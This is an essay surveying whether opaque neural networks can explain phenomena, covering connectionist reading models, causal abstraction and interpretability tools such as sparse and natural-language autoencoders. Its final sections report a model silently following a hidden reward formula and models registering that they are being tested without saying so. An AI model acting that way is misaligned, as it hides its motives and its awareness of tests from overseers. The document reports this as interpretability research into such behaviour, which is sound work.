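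The researchers trained the network by gradient descent on 2,897 one-syllable words, which they presented about 150,000 times in all, common words more often than rare ones. *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading* (Plaut, McClelland and colleagues, 1996) reports that the trained network pronounced 97.3% of the words correctly. Most of the 77 errors were on rare exception words. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right pronunciation than to any that differed by one speech sound.

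The same words were also difficult for the network and for people. People take longer to start saying an exception word than a regular one, but the difference is much smaller for common words. The network takes the same time over every word, so Seidenberg and McClelland compared people's delays with the size of the network's errors, and the two followed the same pattern. The network reproduced effects from more than 20 studies of normal readers.

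The network was much worse than people at reading invented words. On two lists it got 59% and 51% right, while skilled readers got 94% and 89%. The scoring was stricter for the network, but Plaut and colleagues accept that its performance was inadequate even allowing for that. Defenders of the two-mechanism theory had expected this failure. But when Plaut and colleagues coded letters and sounds in a way that made the regularities of English more explicit, their networks read invented words as well as skilled readers do and still got the exceptions right. The weakness seems to have come from the coding, not from relying on one mechanism.

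One working network is enough to refute the claim that no single mechanism could read both exceptions and invented words, whether or not anyone understands its weights. The network is therefore a how-possibly explanation, which leaves open whether people read in the same way.

### What do the units stand for?

In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that networks of this kind are neither theories of human thought nor simulations of theories, although they may help psychologists develop theories. He thought the reading network was too complex to understand, so it had not improved anyone's understanding of reading. Gradient descent had set its weights, and nobody could say what theory of reading they expressed.

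Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, argued that connectionist models, which are built from networks of simple units, can provide a small set of general principles that apply in many domains. His argument depends on a distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories that Goldsmith (1998) sets out in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*. A descriptive theory summarizes the data from a task and predicts more of them, whereas an explanatory theory derives the data from a few concepts that have independent support. Seidenberg's claims about reading included that the mind has no separate entry for each word and that one process handles words of every kind.

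Green argues in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* that a network's units do not amount to a theory. Mendel could not observe genes, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Psychologists who posit a short-term memory store can likewise say what it does. But Green thinks the right answer to why a network has a unit 123 is probably "No reason in particular", since the network would do about as well without it. If a network with 326 units predicts how people behave, nobody concludes that 326 entities govern the behaviour.

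Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the state of the economy, public morale and popular political ideas before various uprisings. The network has 72 hidden units and gives the right outcome every time. The historian has still learned very little about revolutions, because he cannot say what the hidden units represent. Green thinks psychologists can avoid this problem only by treating units as neurons. They would then have to redesign their networks, because a single unit in them typically excites some units and inhibits others, which few neurons in mammals do.

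Goldsmith answers that scientists propose theories, and networks help them develop and test those theories. His example is deep dyslexia, in which readers confuse words that look alike and words with related meanings. David Plaut and Tim Shallice studied a network that made the same mixture of errors when they damaged it. They varied the number of units, the layout and the training, and the mixture hardly changed. It depended on the units having learned to settle into a stable pattern for each familiar meaning.

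This is a good answer to the question about unit 123. If the results are the same with 300 units as with 350, the number of units is an irrelevant detail, like the shapes of molecules in Batterman and Rice's fluids, and the explanation should leave it out. But showing this takes experiments, and the historian has done none. Experiments on networks also cannot show that people's brains settle into patterns the way the networks do.

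### Link uncertainty

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) argues that link uncertainty, rather than complexity, is the main obstacle to understanding phenomena with opaque models. Link uncertainty is Sullivan's term for a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon. It is high when nobody has supplied what Bokulich calls the justificatory step.

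Her first example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, is much simpler than a network. It uses two kinds of coin on a chequerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though every coin would stay put with just 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. Nobody needs to trace each coin's route to learn from the model how mild preferences could divide a city. But explaining why real cities are divided requires evidence that such preferences affect where people move. Researchers had none until long after Schelling published the model, and even then the evidence was limited. If institutional racism had caused all real segregation, the model would explain none of it, however well people understood the model.

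Sullivan accepts that opacity can matter. Someone who knew only that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out would learn nothing about preferences. She argues that the makers of neural networks know more than this, because they know how training works and can find out roughly which parts of an input affect the output. She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

One network from 2017 identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles, and its makers reported that it did so better than dermatologists. The link is strong here because doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan thinks they can therefore use the network to help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. This applies mainly to patients with white skin, because they supplied most of the photographs.

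The link is weaker for Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicts many conditions well, including schizophrenia, but does badly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests does little to predict who will develop it. If so, the network relies on doctors' decisions to order tests as well as on signs of disease. Sullivan suggests strengthening the link with clinical trials, studies that follow patients over time, or further statistical models.

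Her third network guesses whether people are gay or straight from photographs on dating websites. With five photographs of each person, it could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation, because the theory predicts differences in face shape. But the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have no such connection with hormones.

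Since the three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something else must account for the difference in how much people can understand with them. This is persuasive, but evidence about moles does not by itself establish the link in the skin-cancer case. If doctors often put a ruler beside a mole that worries them, a network could do well by responding to rulers, and what doctors know about the appearance of melanomas would be irrelevant to how it works.

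To rule this out, researchers could cover the rulers, change only the colour or outline of the mole in a photograph, and test the network on photographs from clinics with different habits. They would also need biopsies to confirm that the features affecting the output are more common in cancerous moles. Establishing the link therefore takes some knowledge of what the network responds to, and to that extent opacity does make this harder.

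### What a forecaster would have to know

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart objected that Sullivan neglects how-actually explanations. This is a little unfair, since she discusses what such an explanation of segregation would need, but her skin-cancer example does give grounds for the objection. The network doesn't help explain why a mole became cancerous, which is a different question from why a doctor should examine it.

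Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), considers networks that forecast the weather. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict four quantities, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, across the whole globe. They used almost no meteorology, yet their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have beaten conventional models. Suppose that a forecaster runs such a network once and learns that there will be a thunderstorm. On Beisbart's account, she understands why only if she meets five conditions:

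1. She has an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the storm, contains no irrelevant information and includes something explanatory, such as a law, a cause or a mechanism.
2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. She accepts it.
4. She can reason with it, for instance about what would happen if the air were drier.
5. She has good grounds for accepting it.

The list follows the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and the first problem is with the explanation itself. We can write the forecast as an argument: the temperature and pressure have certain values now, the atmosphere turns such values into later ones in the way the network's function does, and so tomorrow's values will be the ones the network predicts. The premise about the atmosphere might implicitly contain the laws of fluid flow, or it might contain only reliable correlations,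 and the forecaster does not know which.

The programmers of a conventional simulation know that it uses the Navier–Stokes equations because they put them there. A forecaster who doesn't know what explanation her neural network contains cannot reason with that explanation, and has little reason to believe it exists. She may learn from long experience which conditions lead the network to forecast storms. Beisbart thinks this would give her some understanding of the weather, but not of why a storm occurs.

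Researchers have occasionally recovered a physical law from a trained network. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets, searched for a formula that matched its internal values, and found Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had designed the network to represent forces between pairs of bodies and had assumed Newton's second and third laws.

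He is more hopeful about running a model several times. Knüsel and Baumberger did this in 2020 with a machine-learning model of the Earth's temperature that was not a neural network. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included the human influence on the climate. This is evidence that human activity is at least part of the cause, as long as the model captures how temperature really depends on human activity and has not left out another cause that changes along with it. Climate scientists must already know a good deal about the explanation to be sure that both conditions hold.

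Sullivan and Beisbart disagree less than they seem to. Beisbart is mostly concerned with someone who runs a network once, and Sullivan with networks that have a body of research around them. Neither thinks that complex calculations alone prevent a model from explaining. But Beisbart also points out that even strong evidence that a network tracks the right correlations would not show that it contains an explanation.

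### When accuracy and fidelity are not enough

One possible remedy is to explain the network with a method such as LIME and treat the result as an account of the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this would fail even if the network were perfectly accurate and the account of it perfectly faithful. Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the network's predictions with actual outcomes, and fidelity by comparing the account with the network. Neither comparison shows whether the network works the way the phenomenon does.

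The first example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Maps of what the networks responded to highlighted, among other things, the markers that label the left or right side of the body. When researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so the markers helped to predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps had accurately shown what the networks responded to, but people needed knowledge of X-rays to recognize that a marker is not a sign of disease.

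The problem is harder if a misleading feature accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose radiographers always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that responds to position could make the same predictions on every X-ray anyone can collect as one that responds to diseased lungs, so collecting more X-rays would not help. Researchers would have to alter an image to show disease in a patient positioned like a healthy one, or find a ward where radiographers position everyone the same way.

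Even a network that gives the right output for every possible input may calculate it differently from the process it models. For example, (*x* + 1)² − *x*² − 1 always equals 2*x*, so a network could double 3 by calculating 16 − 9 − 1. An accurate account of this network would describe squaring and subtracting, even if the process it modelled added 3 to itself.

Oh and Jin conclude that an accurate network and a faithful account of it can suggest how a phenomenon might work, but only other evidence can show how it actually works. They apply this conclusion to detailed accounts of the circuits inside a network as well as to methods like LIME. Building a known causal structure into the network does not avoid the problem, because the builders supply that structure, much as they supplied Newton's laws to the network trained on planets.

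They are right that even perfect accuracy cannot establish mechanisms, but they go a little too far in saying the same of counterfactual dependence. On Woodward's view, knowing how an outcome depends on things that people could change is already explanatory. A network that correctly predicted the result of every such change would provide this knowledge, whatever happened inside it. However, researchers would have to test the network by making the changes, and not only on data they had already collected.

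### Explanations that a model leads to

A model can help people find an explanation without being part of it. In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan define a model explanation more strictly than Bokulich does, as one whose core is identical to the core of the model's content. They call an explanation model-induced if building or using a model was decisive in arriving at it.

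Honeybees tend to leave a food source before their honey sacs are full. Biologists have explained this using a model whose assumptions are nearly all false, including that the population of bees is arbitrarily large. They concluded that bees maximize the energy they gain per unit of energy they spend, rather than the rate at which they take energy in. The size of the population is not part of this explanation. Similarly, a model of ocean waves may assume infinitely deep water, although the explanation requires only that the water be deep enough for its exact depth not to matter.

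Lawler and Sullivan say the same about the sparrows. The hawk–dove game helped to show that a mixture of dark and pale birds is stable and successful, and this fact, not the game, belongs in the explanation. If they are right, false models are much less of a threat to the requirement that explanations be true. Bokulich would still call the sparrow case a model explanation, so the disagreement is partly about words.

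The distinction is still useful for opaque networks. The reading network suggests that people hesitate over *pint* because what they have learned from *mint*, *lint* and *print* conflicts with the right pronunciation, and *pint* is not common enough to outweigh them. This explanation mentions none of the 170,000 weights, so people can follow it without understanding them. But it needs its own evidence, which has to come from experiments on readers. Similarly, a skin-cancer network might lead doctors to a visual sign they had overlooked. If biopsies then confirmed that the sign was associated with cancer, doctors could explain their suspicion of a mole without mentioning the network. The forecaster who has only the network's prediction of a storm has no such explanation.

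### Linking an explaining model to a trained network

The same reasoning applies when the phenomenon is a trained network and the model used to explain it is another opaque network. Contrary to the regress objection, we don't have to explain the second network first, but we do have to show that its outputs depend on how the trained network works.

Engineers have an advantage over doctors and meteorologists because they can copy a trained network, change any part of it and run it on any input. Suppose an explaining network's output is that a customer's postcode caused a bank's network to reject her application. Engineers could test this by changing only the postcode. If postcode and income always go together in the bank's records, they will have to invent applications that separate the two, like the altered X-ray showing a sick patient in a healthy patient's position.

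They should also check that the report depends on the bank's network and not just on the application. They can retrain a copy of the network to ignore postcodes, then run the explaining network on the copy. If the explaining network still gives the postcode as the reason, it is probably reporting what usually explains a refusal, much as the Frogger commentator gave the reasons a person would usually give. Engineers can also train a network to decide for reasons they have chosen, as researchers did with the snow behind the wolves, and see whether the explaining network finds them. Some of these reasons should be unlike anything in the explaining network's training, since it may find familiar reasons but miss new ones.

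These tests can support a claim about what the decision depends on, but a claim about the steps inside the network needs further evidence, because two networks can give the same output for every input and still calculate it differently. If the explaining network's output is that the bank's network combines postcode and income into a single score before deciding, engineers will have to find the activations that carry this score, alter them and check that the decision changes as that description implies.

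## An algorithm as an explanation of a trained network

Grimsley would object that engineers cannot change the activations inside the bank's network in the way a causal explanation requires. If he is right, no description of a network's inner steps could pass a causal test, however short and readable.

### Changing one thing inside a network

Grimsley thinks the units are too entangled for a surgical intervention, one that affects the outcome only through the factor changed, as Woodward requires. He relies mainly on the experiments with attention weights, which many researchers had treated as a measure of each word's importance to the output. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) describes the work that cast doubt on this. Jain and Wallace, using the film reviews, shuffled the weights at random, then searched for the weights that differed most from the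 originals without changing the output. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, and the output often stayed the same.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that some of the tasks were so easy that attention hardly mattered. Networks did just as well on them with every attention weight set to the same value. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the experimenters had altered the attention layer without changing the rest of the network. When they allowed only attention weights consistent with the rest of the network, they could alter the weights much less without changing the output.

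These results about attention weights are a poor reason to give up on interventions, because the experimenters got them by intervening. They changed the weights, saw little effect on the output, and concluded that the output did not depend much on them.

In his solo paper, Grimsley accepts that the changes to the attention weights were surgical, but denies that anyone could make surgical changes to the rest of the network. In his paper with Mayfield and Bursten, he denies that even the changes to the attention weights were surgical, because the experimenters did not hold all the other relevant variables constant. This is hard to reconcile with Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the rest of the network had stayed fixed.

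Grimsley and colleagues also give an example in which one variable affects another only through several intermediate variables. They think surgery is impossible here because holding the intermediate variables fixed would block the effect. But Woodward's condition does not require holding them fixed. Flipping a light switch, for example, satisfies the condition as long as it affects the lamp only through the wiring, even though the current changes.

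Experimenters can easily meet this condition in a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that experimenters can intervene at any point and with arbitrary precision. They pause the calculation, overwrite an activation and let the later layers run. The later activations then change only because of the overwritten one.

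Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran the kind of experiment Grimsley thought impossible, using GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. Given a text such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Munigety ran pairs of texts that differed only in the names, then copied the output of a single attention head, one of 144 in the model, from one run into the other. For one head, this shifted the model's preference between the names by about as much as replacing the whole text. Other heads also had effects, one of them in the opposite direction, so the model's choice of name does not depend on this head alone.

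He argues more convincingly that a complete account of the causal relations among a network's units would be too long for anyone to follow. More interventions would only make the account longer. People need a short description that covers many interventions, and a way to check whether it is correct.

### A network that adds three numbers

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. An article by the Stanford AI Lab introduces it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose that the network always gets the sum right, and someone proposes that it works in two steps:

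*S* = *x* + *y*

output = *S* + *z*

Checking more sums cannot confirm that the network first computes *S* = *x* + *y*, because adding *y* and *z* first would give the same totals. The experimenters therefore pick a part of the network that might carry *S*, such as one unit in the hidden layer. They run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record that unit's activation. Then they run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the unit's activation with the recorded one. If the unit carries *S*, it now holds 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention.

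One successful swap proves little. Suppose that the unit carries *y* + *z*, and the network adds *x* afterwards. Copying the unit's value from the run on (4, 5, 6) gives an output of 1 + 11, which is also 12. If the experimenters copy it from a run on (4, 5, 7) instead, the proposed algorithm still implies 12, but this network gives 13. They therefore make many swaps and calculate the share whose outputs match the algorithm's predictions, which they call interchange intervention accuracy. A network can get every ordinary example right and still score badly on this measure.

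Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general requirement. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and let ω translate a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. Then for every change *i* that the translation covers,

τ(Run(network with *i*)) = Run(algorithm with ω(*i*))

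Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with that change.

This directly tests Bokulich's condition on counterfactual dependence. For example, the algorithm predicts what the output would be if the first two numbers added up to 9 and the third were still 3, and the experimenters can check each such prediction on the network. LIME's equations relate only inputs to outputs, so they could not distinguish a network that adds *x* and *y* first from one that starts with *y* and *z*.

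In most trained networks, no single unit corresponds to a variable like *S*. The adding network might have two hidden units with activations *S* + 3*z* and *S* − *z*, and output half their total. The activations would be 12 and 0 for (1, 2, 3), and 27 and 3 for (4, 5, 6). Copying only the first unit's activation from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) would give an output of 13.5, and copying only the second unit's would give 7.5. But experimenters can still recover *S* by adding a quarter of the first activation to three quarters of the second. To set *S* to 9 and keep *z* at 3, they have to change the activations to 18 and 6, which gives an output of 12, as the algorithm predicts.

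Researchers found something similar in a network trained on a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle has two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. According to Geiger and colleagues, the researchers could not find separate groups of units for the two intermediate results. They found both after rotating a layer's activations, which means mixing them in fixed proportions, much as in the recipe for *S*.

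An algorithm can explain a network without matching it perfectly. If a network gives the wrong answer for one unusual pair, an algorithm that includes that exception will fit better than the simple one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple algorithm may still be the better explanation, partly because it lets us call the exception a mistake. The simple algorithm is a reasonable idealization as long as whoever offers it also reports how often the network departs from it.

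### Do the variables correspond to real parts?

Mechanists such as Craver would also ask what *S* corresponds to in the network. Kaplan and Craver (2011) argued in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism responsible, and the dependencies between them to causal relations. Otherwise the model merely redescribes the phenomenon. Bohr's model of the atom fails this requirement because nothing in the atom corresponds to its orbits.

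A successful series of swaps partly meets it, but *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) warns that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of activations. The network with *S* + 3*z* and *S* − *z* would fail this test because both units contain both variables. It would pass after someone rewrote the two activations as *S* and *z*.

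*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends studying networks the way biologists study organisms. Researchers break an ability down into simpler ones (decomposition), assign each of these to a part of the network (localization), and try to rebuild the ability from the parts (recomposition). Chris Olah and his colleagues took all three steps with InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. They found units that respond to curves and traced their connections back towards the input. Units that detect simple edges feed units that detect rough lines. These feed units for clearer lines and rudimentary curves, which feed the curve units.

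The units might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the researchers tested them with artificial images and found that colour and filling made no difference. One of the researchers then followed the description to set the weights of another network by hand, and that network's responses to the same images were very similar to the original's. A few sentences can describe what the trained circuit does, even though it has more than 50,000 weights.

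Kästner and Crook consider the hand-built network a severe test, meaning one that a wrong description would probably have failed. It shows that the described steps are enough to detect curves. It would not by itself show that InceptionV1 uses those steps, because two networks can produce similar responses through different calculations. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses them comes from tracing its connections. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the same distinction, between an explanation whose outputs match the network's and one whose intermediate steps also match, layer by layer. Only the second meets their standard for being faithful to how the network works.

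A strict mechanist might deny that a neural network is a mechanism, because it is a calculation that can run on many kinds of computer, and a complete mechanistic explanation would include the physical parts. Rabiza replies in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that accounts like the one of the curve units can be "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out some of the structure. A sketch is enough for most purposes. The choice of chip doesn't affect whether a network labels a photograph "cat", although it might matter in a self-driving car that has to react in time.

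### When the translation does the work

A recipe for *S* can mislead even when it is simple enough to check by hand, as it was in the two-unit network. Suppose another network passes *x*, *y* and *z* unchanged to an output unit that adds all three at once. No part of it computes *x* + *y*, but an experimenter can define *S* as the total of the first two activations. To set *S* to 9 during the run on (1, 2, 3), she changes the first activation from 1 to 7 and leaves the others alone. The output is 12, as the algorithm predicts. Every other test will succeed too, and so will every test of an algorithm that adds *y* and *z* first, even though the intermediate sums exist only in her translation.

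Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that each layer has some set of activations that leads to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated translation could in effect identify the input from the activations, work out what the algorithm would do and choose activations that make the network give that answer. The network need not carry out the algorithm's steps, because the translation does so.

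Sutter and colleagues tested this on the puzzle about pairs, using a network with three layers. When they allowed only linear translations, which mix activations in fixed proportions, the match became much worse in the third layer. When they used a more flexible translation, itself a neural network with ten layers, the match was nearly perfect in all three layers of the original network. Flexible translations also reached over 80% accuracy on puzzle networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

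They also tested language models on completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names and then chooses between them. With a flexible translation, language models with random weights matched this algorithm 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. Two small models still could not do it after full training, and the researchers aligned the algorithm with those as well, though less closely.

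A perfect score can therefore be uninformative about the network. Grimsley's second black box reappears here as the ten-layer translation between the algorithm and the network's activations. People can read the algorithm but not the translation. An opaque instrument can still be trustworthy if it gives the right results in cases where people already know the answer. A language model with random weights is such a case, since it has not learned an algorithm for choosing names. The flexible translation fails this check, much as the Frogger commentator could not distinguish programs that moved for different reasons.

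### What would make a match informative?

Philosophers of mind met a similar problem. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if almost any pairing of physical states with computational states is allowed, then saying that a brain carries out a certain computation is trivial, because countless other things carry it out too. David Chalmers answered that the parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system, with the same causal relations between them. Sutter and colleagues' theorem suggests that this requirement is not enough without some limit on how people may define the parts.

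One possible limit is to allow only linear translations. When Sutter and colleagues followed a language model with 410 million weights through its training, the score for linear translations rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. The most flexible translation scored nearly 100% throughout, even before the model had learned anything. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but admit they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations. Sometimes even a linear translation scored higher than the model did on the task, so the translation may have been supplying some of the answers.

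A network might also store a variable in a way that no linear translation can recover, as small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have done. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model after its general training, so restricting translations to linear ones is a sensible starting point. The restriction does not remove the problem completely, because the experimenter's definition of *S* in the network that adds all three numbers at once was linear. Testing the rival algorithm would have helped her more. Both orders of addition pass every test, so she has no reason to prefer either, and it is better to say that the network adds the three numbers together.

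Geiger and colleagues reply differently. They accept that a network carries out an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some translation connects the two, because anyone who has the translation can use it to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do with untried inputs or after further training, not only why it produced a fixed list of outputs, and a good explanation should help them predict this. For example, if a network solves the puzzle by comparing the objects within each pair, it should still solve it when arrows replace some of the shapes.

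The results for flexible translations support this reply. These translations worked on new examples that resembled those used to fit them, but failed on sentences with names that were not in the fitting examples, so a test that used only familiar names would have been misleading. By contrast, Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which linear translations helped to predict how models would perform on unfamiliar versions of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might be given the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. The models tended to succeed when their activations showed that they were applying their existing algorithm to the new input.

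Kästner and Crook give a simpler example of a successful prediction. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, could classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method like LIME might highlight the label, but that would not explain why the label mattered more than the apple. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Anyone who knows about these units can predict similar mistakes with other objects and labels.

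Requiring new predictions seems the best answer to the translation problem, because it does not depend on knowing in advance how networks store information. It also provides something like Bokulich's justificatory step, since the range of successful predictions indicates how far to trust the algorithm. However, the result depends on which new cases people think to try. As an easy safeguard, researchers could also fit the same kind of translation to a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the match is no evidence of what training produced.

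### A readable stand-in for a layer

All these tests start from a proposed algorithm, and for most of what a language model does, nobody has one. Researchers therefore also look for the variables first, by training a second network with more readable parts. One such network, a sparse autoencoder, converts the activations of a layer into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given input. It then rebuilds the activations from the list. Rabiza describes how researchers at Anthropic turned a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. A judge who did not know which were features and which were original units found the features much easier to interpret.

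A sparse autoencoder can substitute for a layer to the extent that its reconstructed activations match the originals. Munigety trained one on GPT-2 small's activations at the point where the model predicts a name, and it reproduced 99.7% of their variance. Some of its features responded much more strongly to one name than to the others. But the fifteen features Munigety selected for this reason accounted for only 31% of the variance, so most of what the autoencoder reproduced was in features with no known connection to the task.

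Variance is also a poor guide to what the output depends on, because an activation can vary a great deal without affecting the output. Munigety therefore removed features to test their effect. Removing a name's feature lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7, on a scale where the right name normally led the wrong one by 3.73. When Munigety removed all fifteen features at once, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time, so the features have some effect on the choice but are rarely necessary for getting it right.

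The features that looked most informative, those that responded most exclusively to one name, tended to have less effect on the output. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features could still respond to the right names while having much less effect on the model's choice, whereas the attention head from the earlier experiment shifted the preference almost as far as before. This is a single experiment on a small model, but it is a good reason to test what a feature does before relying on its label.

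The autoencoder's features are at most candidates for variables in an algorithm. To explain how GPT-2 small chooses a name, someone would still have to propose how the features combine and test the proposal with swaps like those in the adding network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this line of research depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms behind a network's success on new inputs, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The curve units in InceptionV1 are evidence that the conjecture holds for some parts of some networks, but Lillicrap and Kording's comparison with Go is a reason to doubt that it holds for everything a large network does.

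## Networks trained to put activations into words

A large language model has too many parts for people to describe one at a time, so researchers have given the job to other language models. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe every neuron of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. A language model then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be at each word of a text, and the researchers scored the description by comparing these predictions with the neuron's real activity. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more out of 1. They add that the scoring model is itself opaque, so a high score may partly reflect that model's skill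 at recognizing patterns. OpenAI's researchers also acknowledged that a description can score well by mentioning something that merely accompanies what the neuron responds to.

### From an activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained networks to describe everything a layer computes at a given word, instead of describing one neuron at a time. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that restores it, and in this paper the compressed form is ordinary English.

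The first network, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the target model, the language model under study. It receives a fixed instruction to describe an activation, with the activation *h* (a long list of numbers) inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It produces a text *z* of four or five short passages. The second network, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that produced *h*. It receives only *z* and produces *ĥ*, an estimate of *h*. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

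Plain copies don't work because the verbalizer, which has never received an activation in place of a word, produces nonsense. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of various passages, and first trained both networks on these summaries. Training then continues without correct descriptions. The verbalizer generates texts, and training makes those that lead to close reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps its style from drifting too far from that of the summaries. In some early runs without the summaries, the texts became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

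The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose that an activation in a bank's network is a single number, 2 for applicants with low incomes and 8 for those with high incomes, and that the two are equally common. Someone who always guessed the average, 5, would have a squared error of 9 and a score of 0. If the reconstructions were always off by 1.5, the squared error would be 2.25 and the score 0.75. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas training on the summaries alone typically gives 0.3 to 0.4.

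### What auditors have found with it

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In five such conversations, the verbalizer's texts mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

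The researchers also edited the verbalizer's text and tested the effect on the target model, Opus 4.6. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They converted both versions of the text back into activations and added the difference to the model's real activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

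In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's texts and added the difference as before, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the mouse example because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the setup.

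The researchers were especially interested in whether a model registers that someone is testing it without mentioning this in its output. They applied the verbalizer to 16 standard tests. In ten of them, more than 5% of the transcripts had at least one verbalizer text that referred to an evaluation, and in seven of these ten the model's output never did. Only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions had such a text, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test questions to look like real requests tended to make these references rarer.

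### False claims

The verbalizer's texts also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the passage that the target model had been processing, since these can be compared with the original. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more reliable. The researchers therefore recommend reading the texts for their themes and treating them as hypotheses to check by other methods.

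Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, offers one reason why the false details survive. Using a verbalizer released for Qwen 2.5, an open model, Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, though the true share could be higher because the test is not very sensitive. But the reconstructions also held up when the text was paraphrased and got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, so they seem to depend on the gist of a text and very little on its details. Training does little to remove a false detail or preserve a true one if the detail hardly affects the reconstruction.

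### Identifying an activation without describing it

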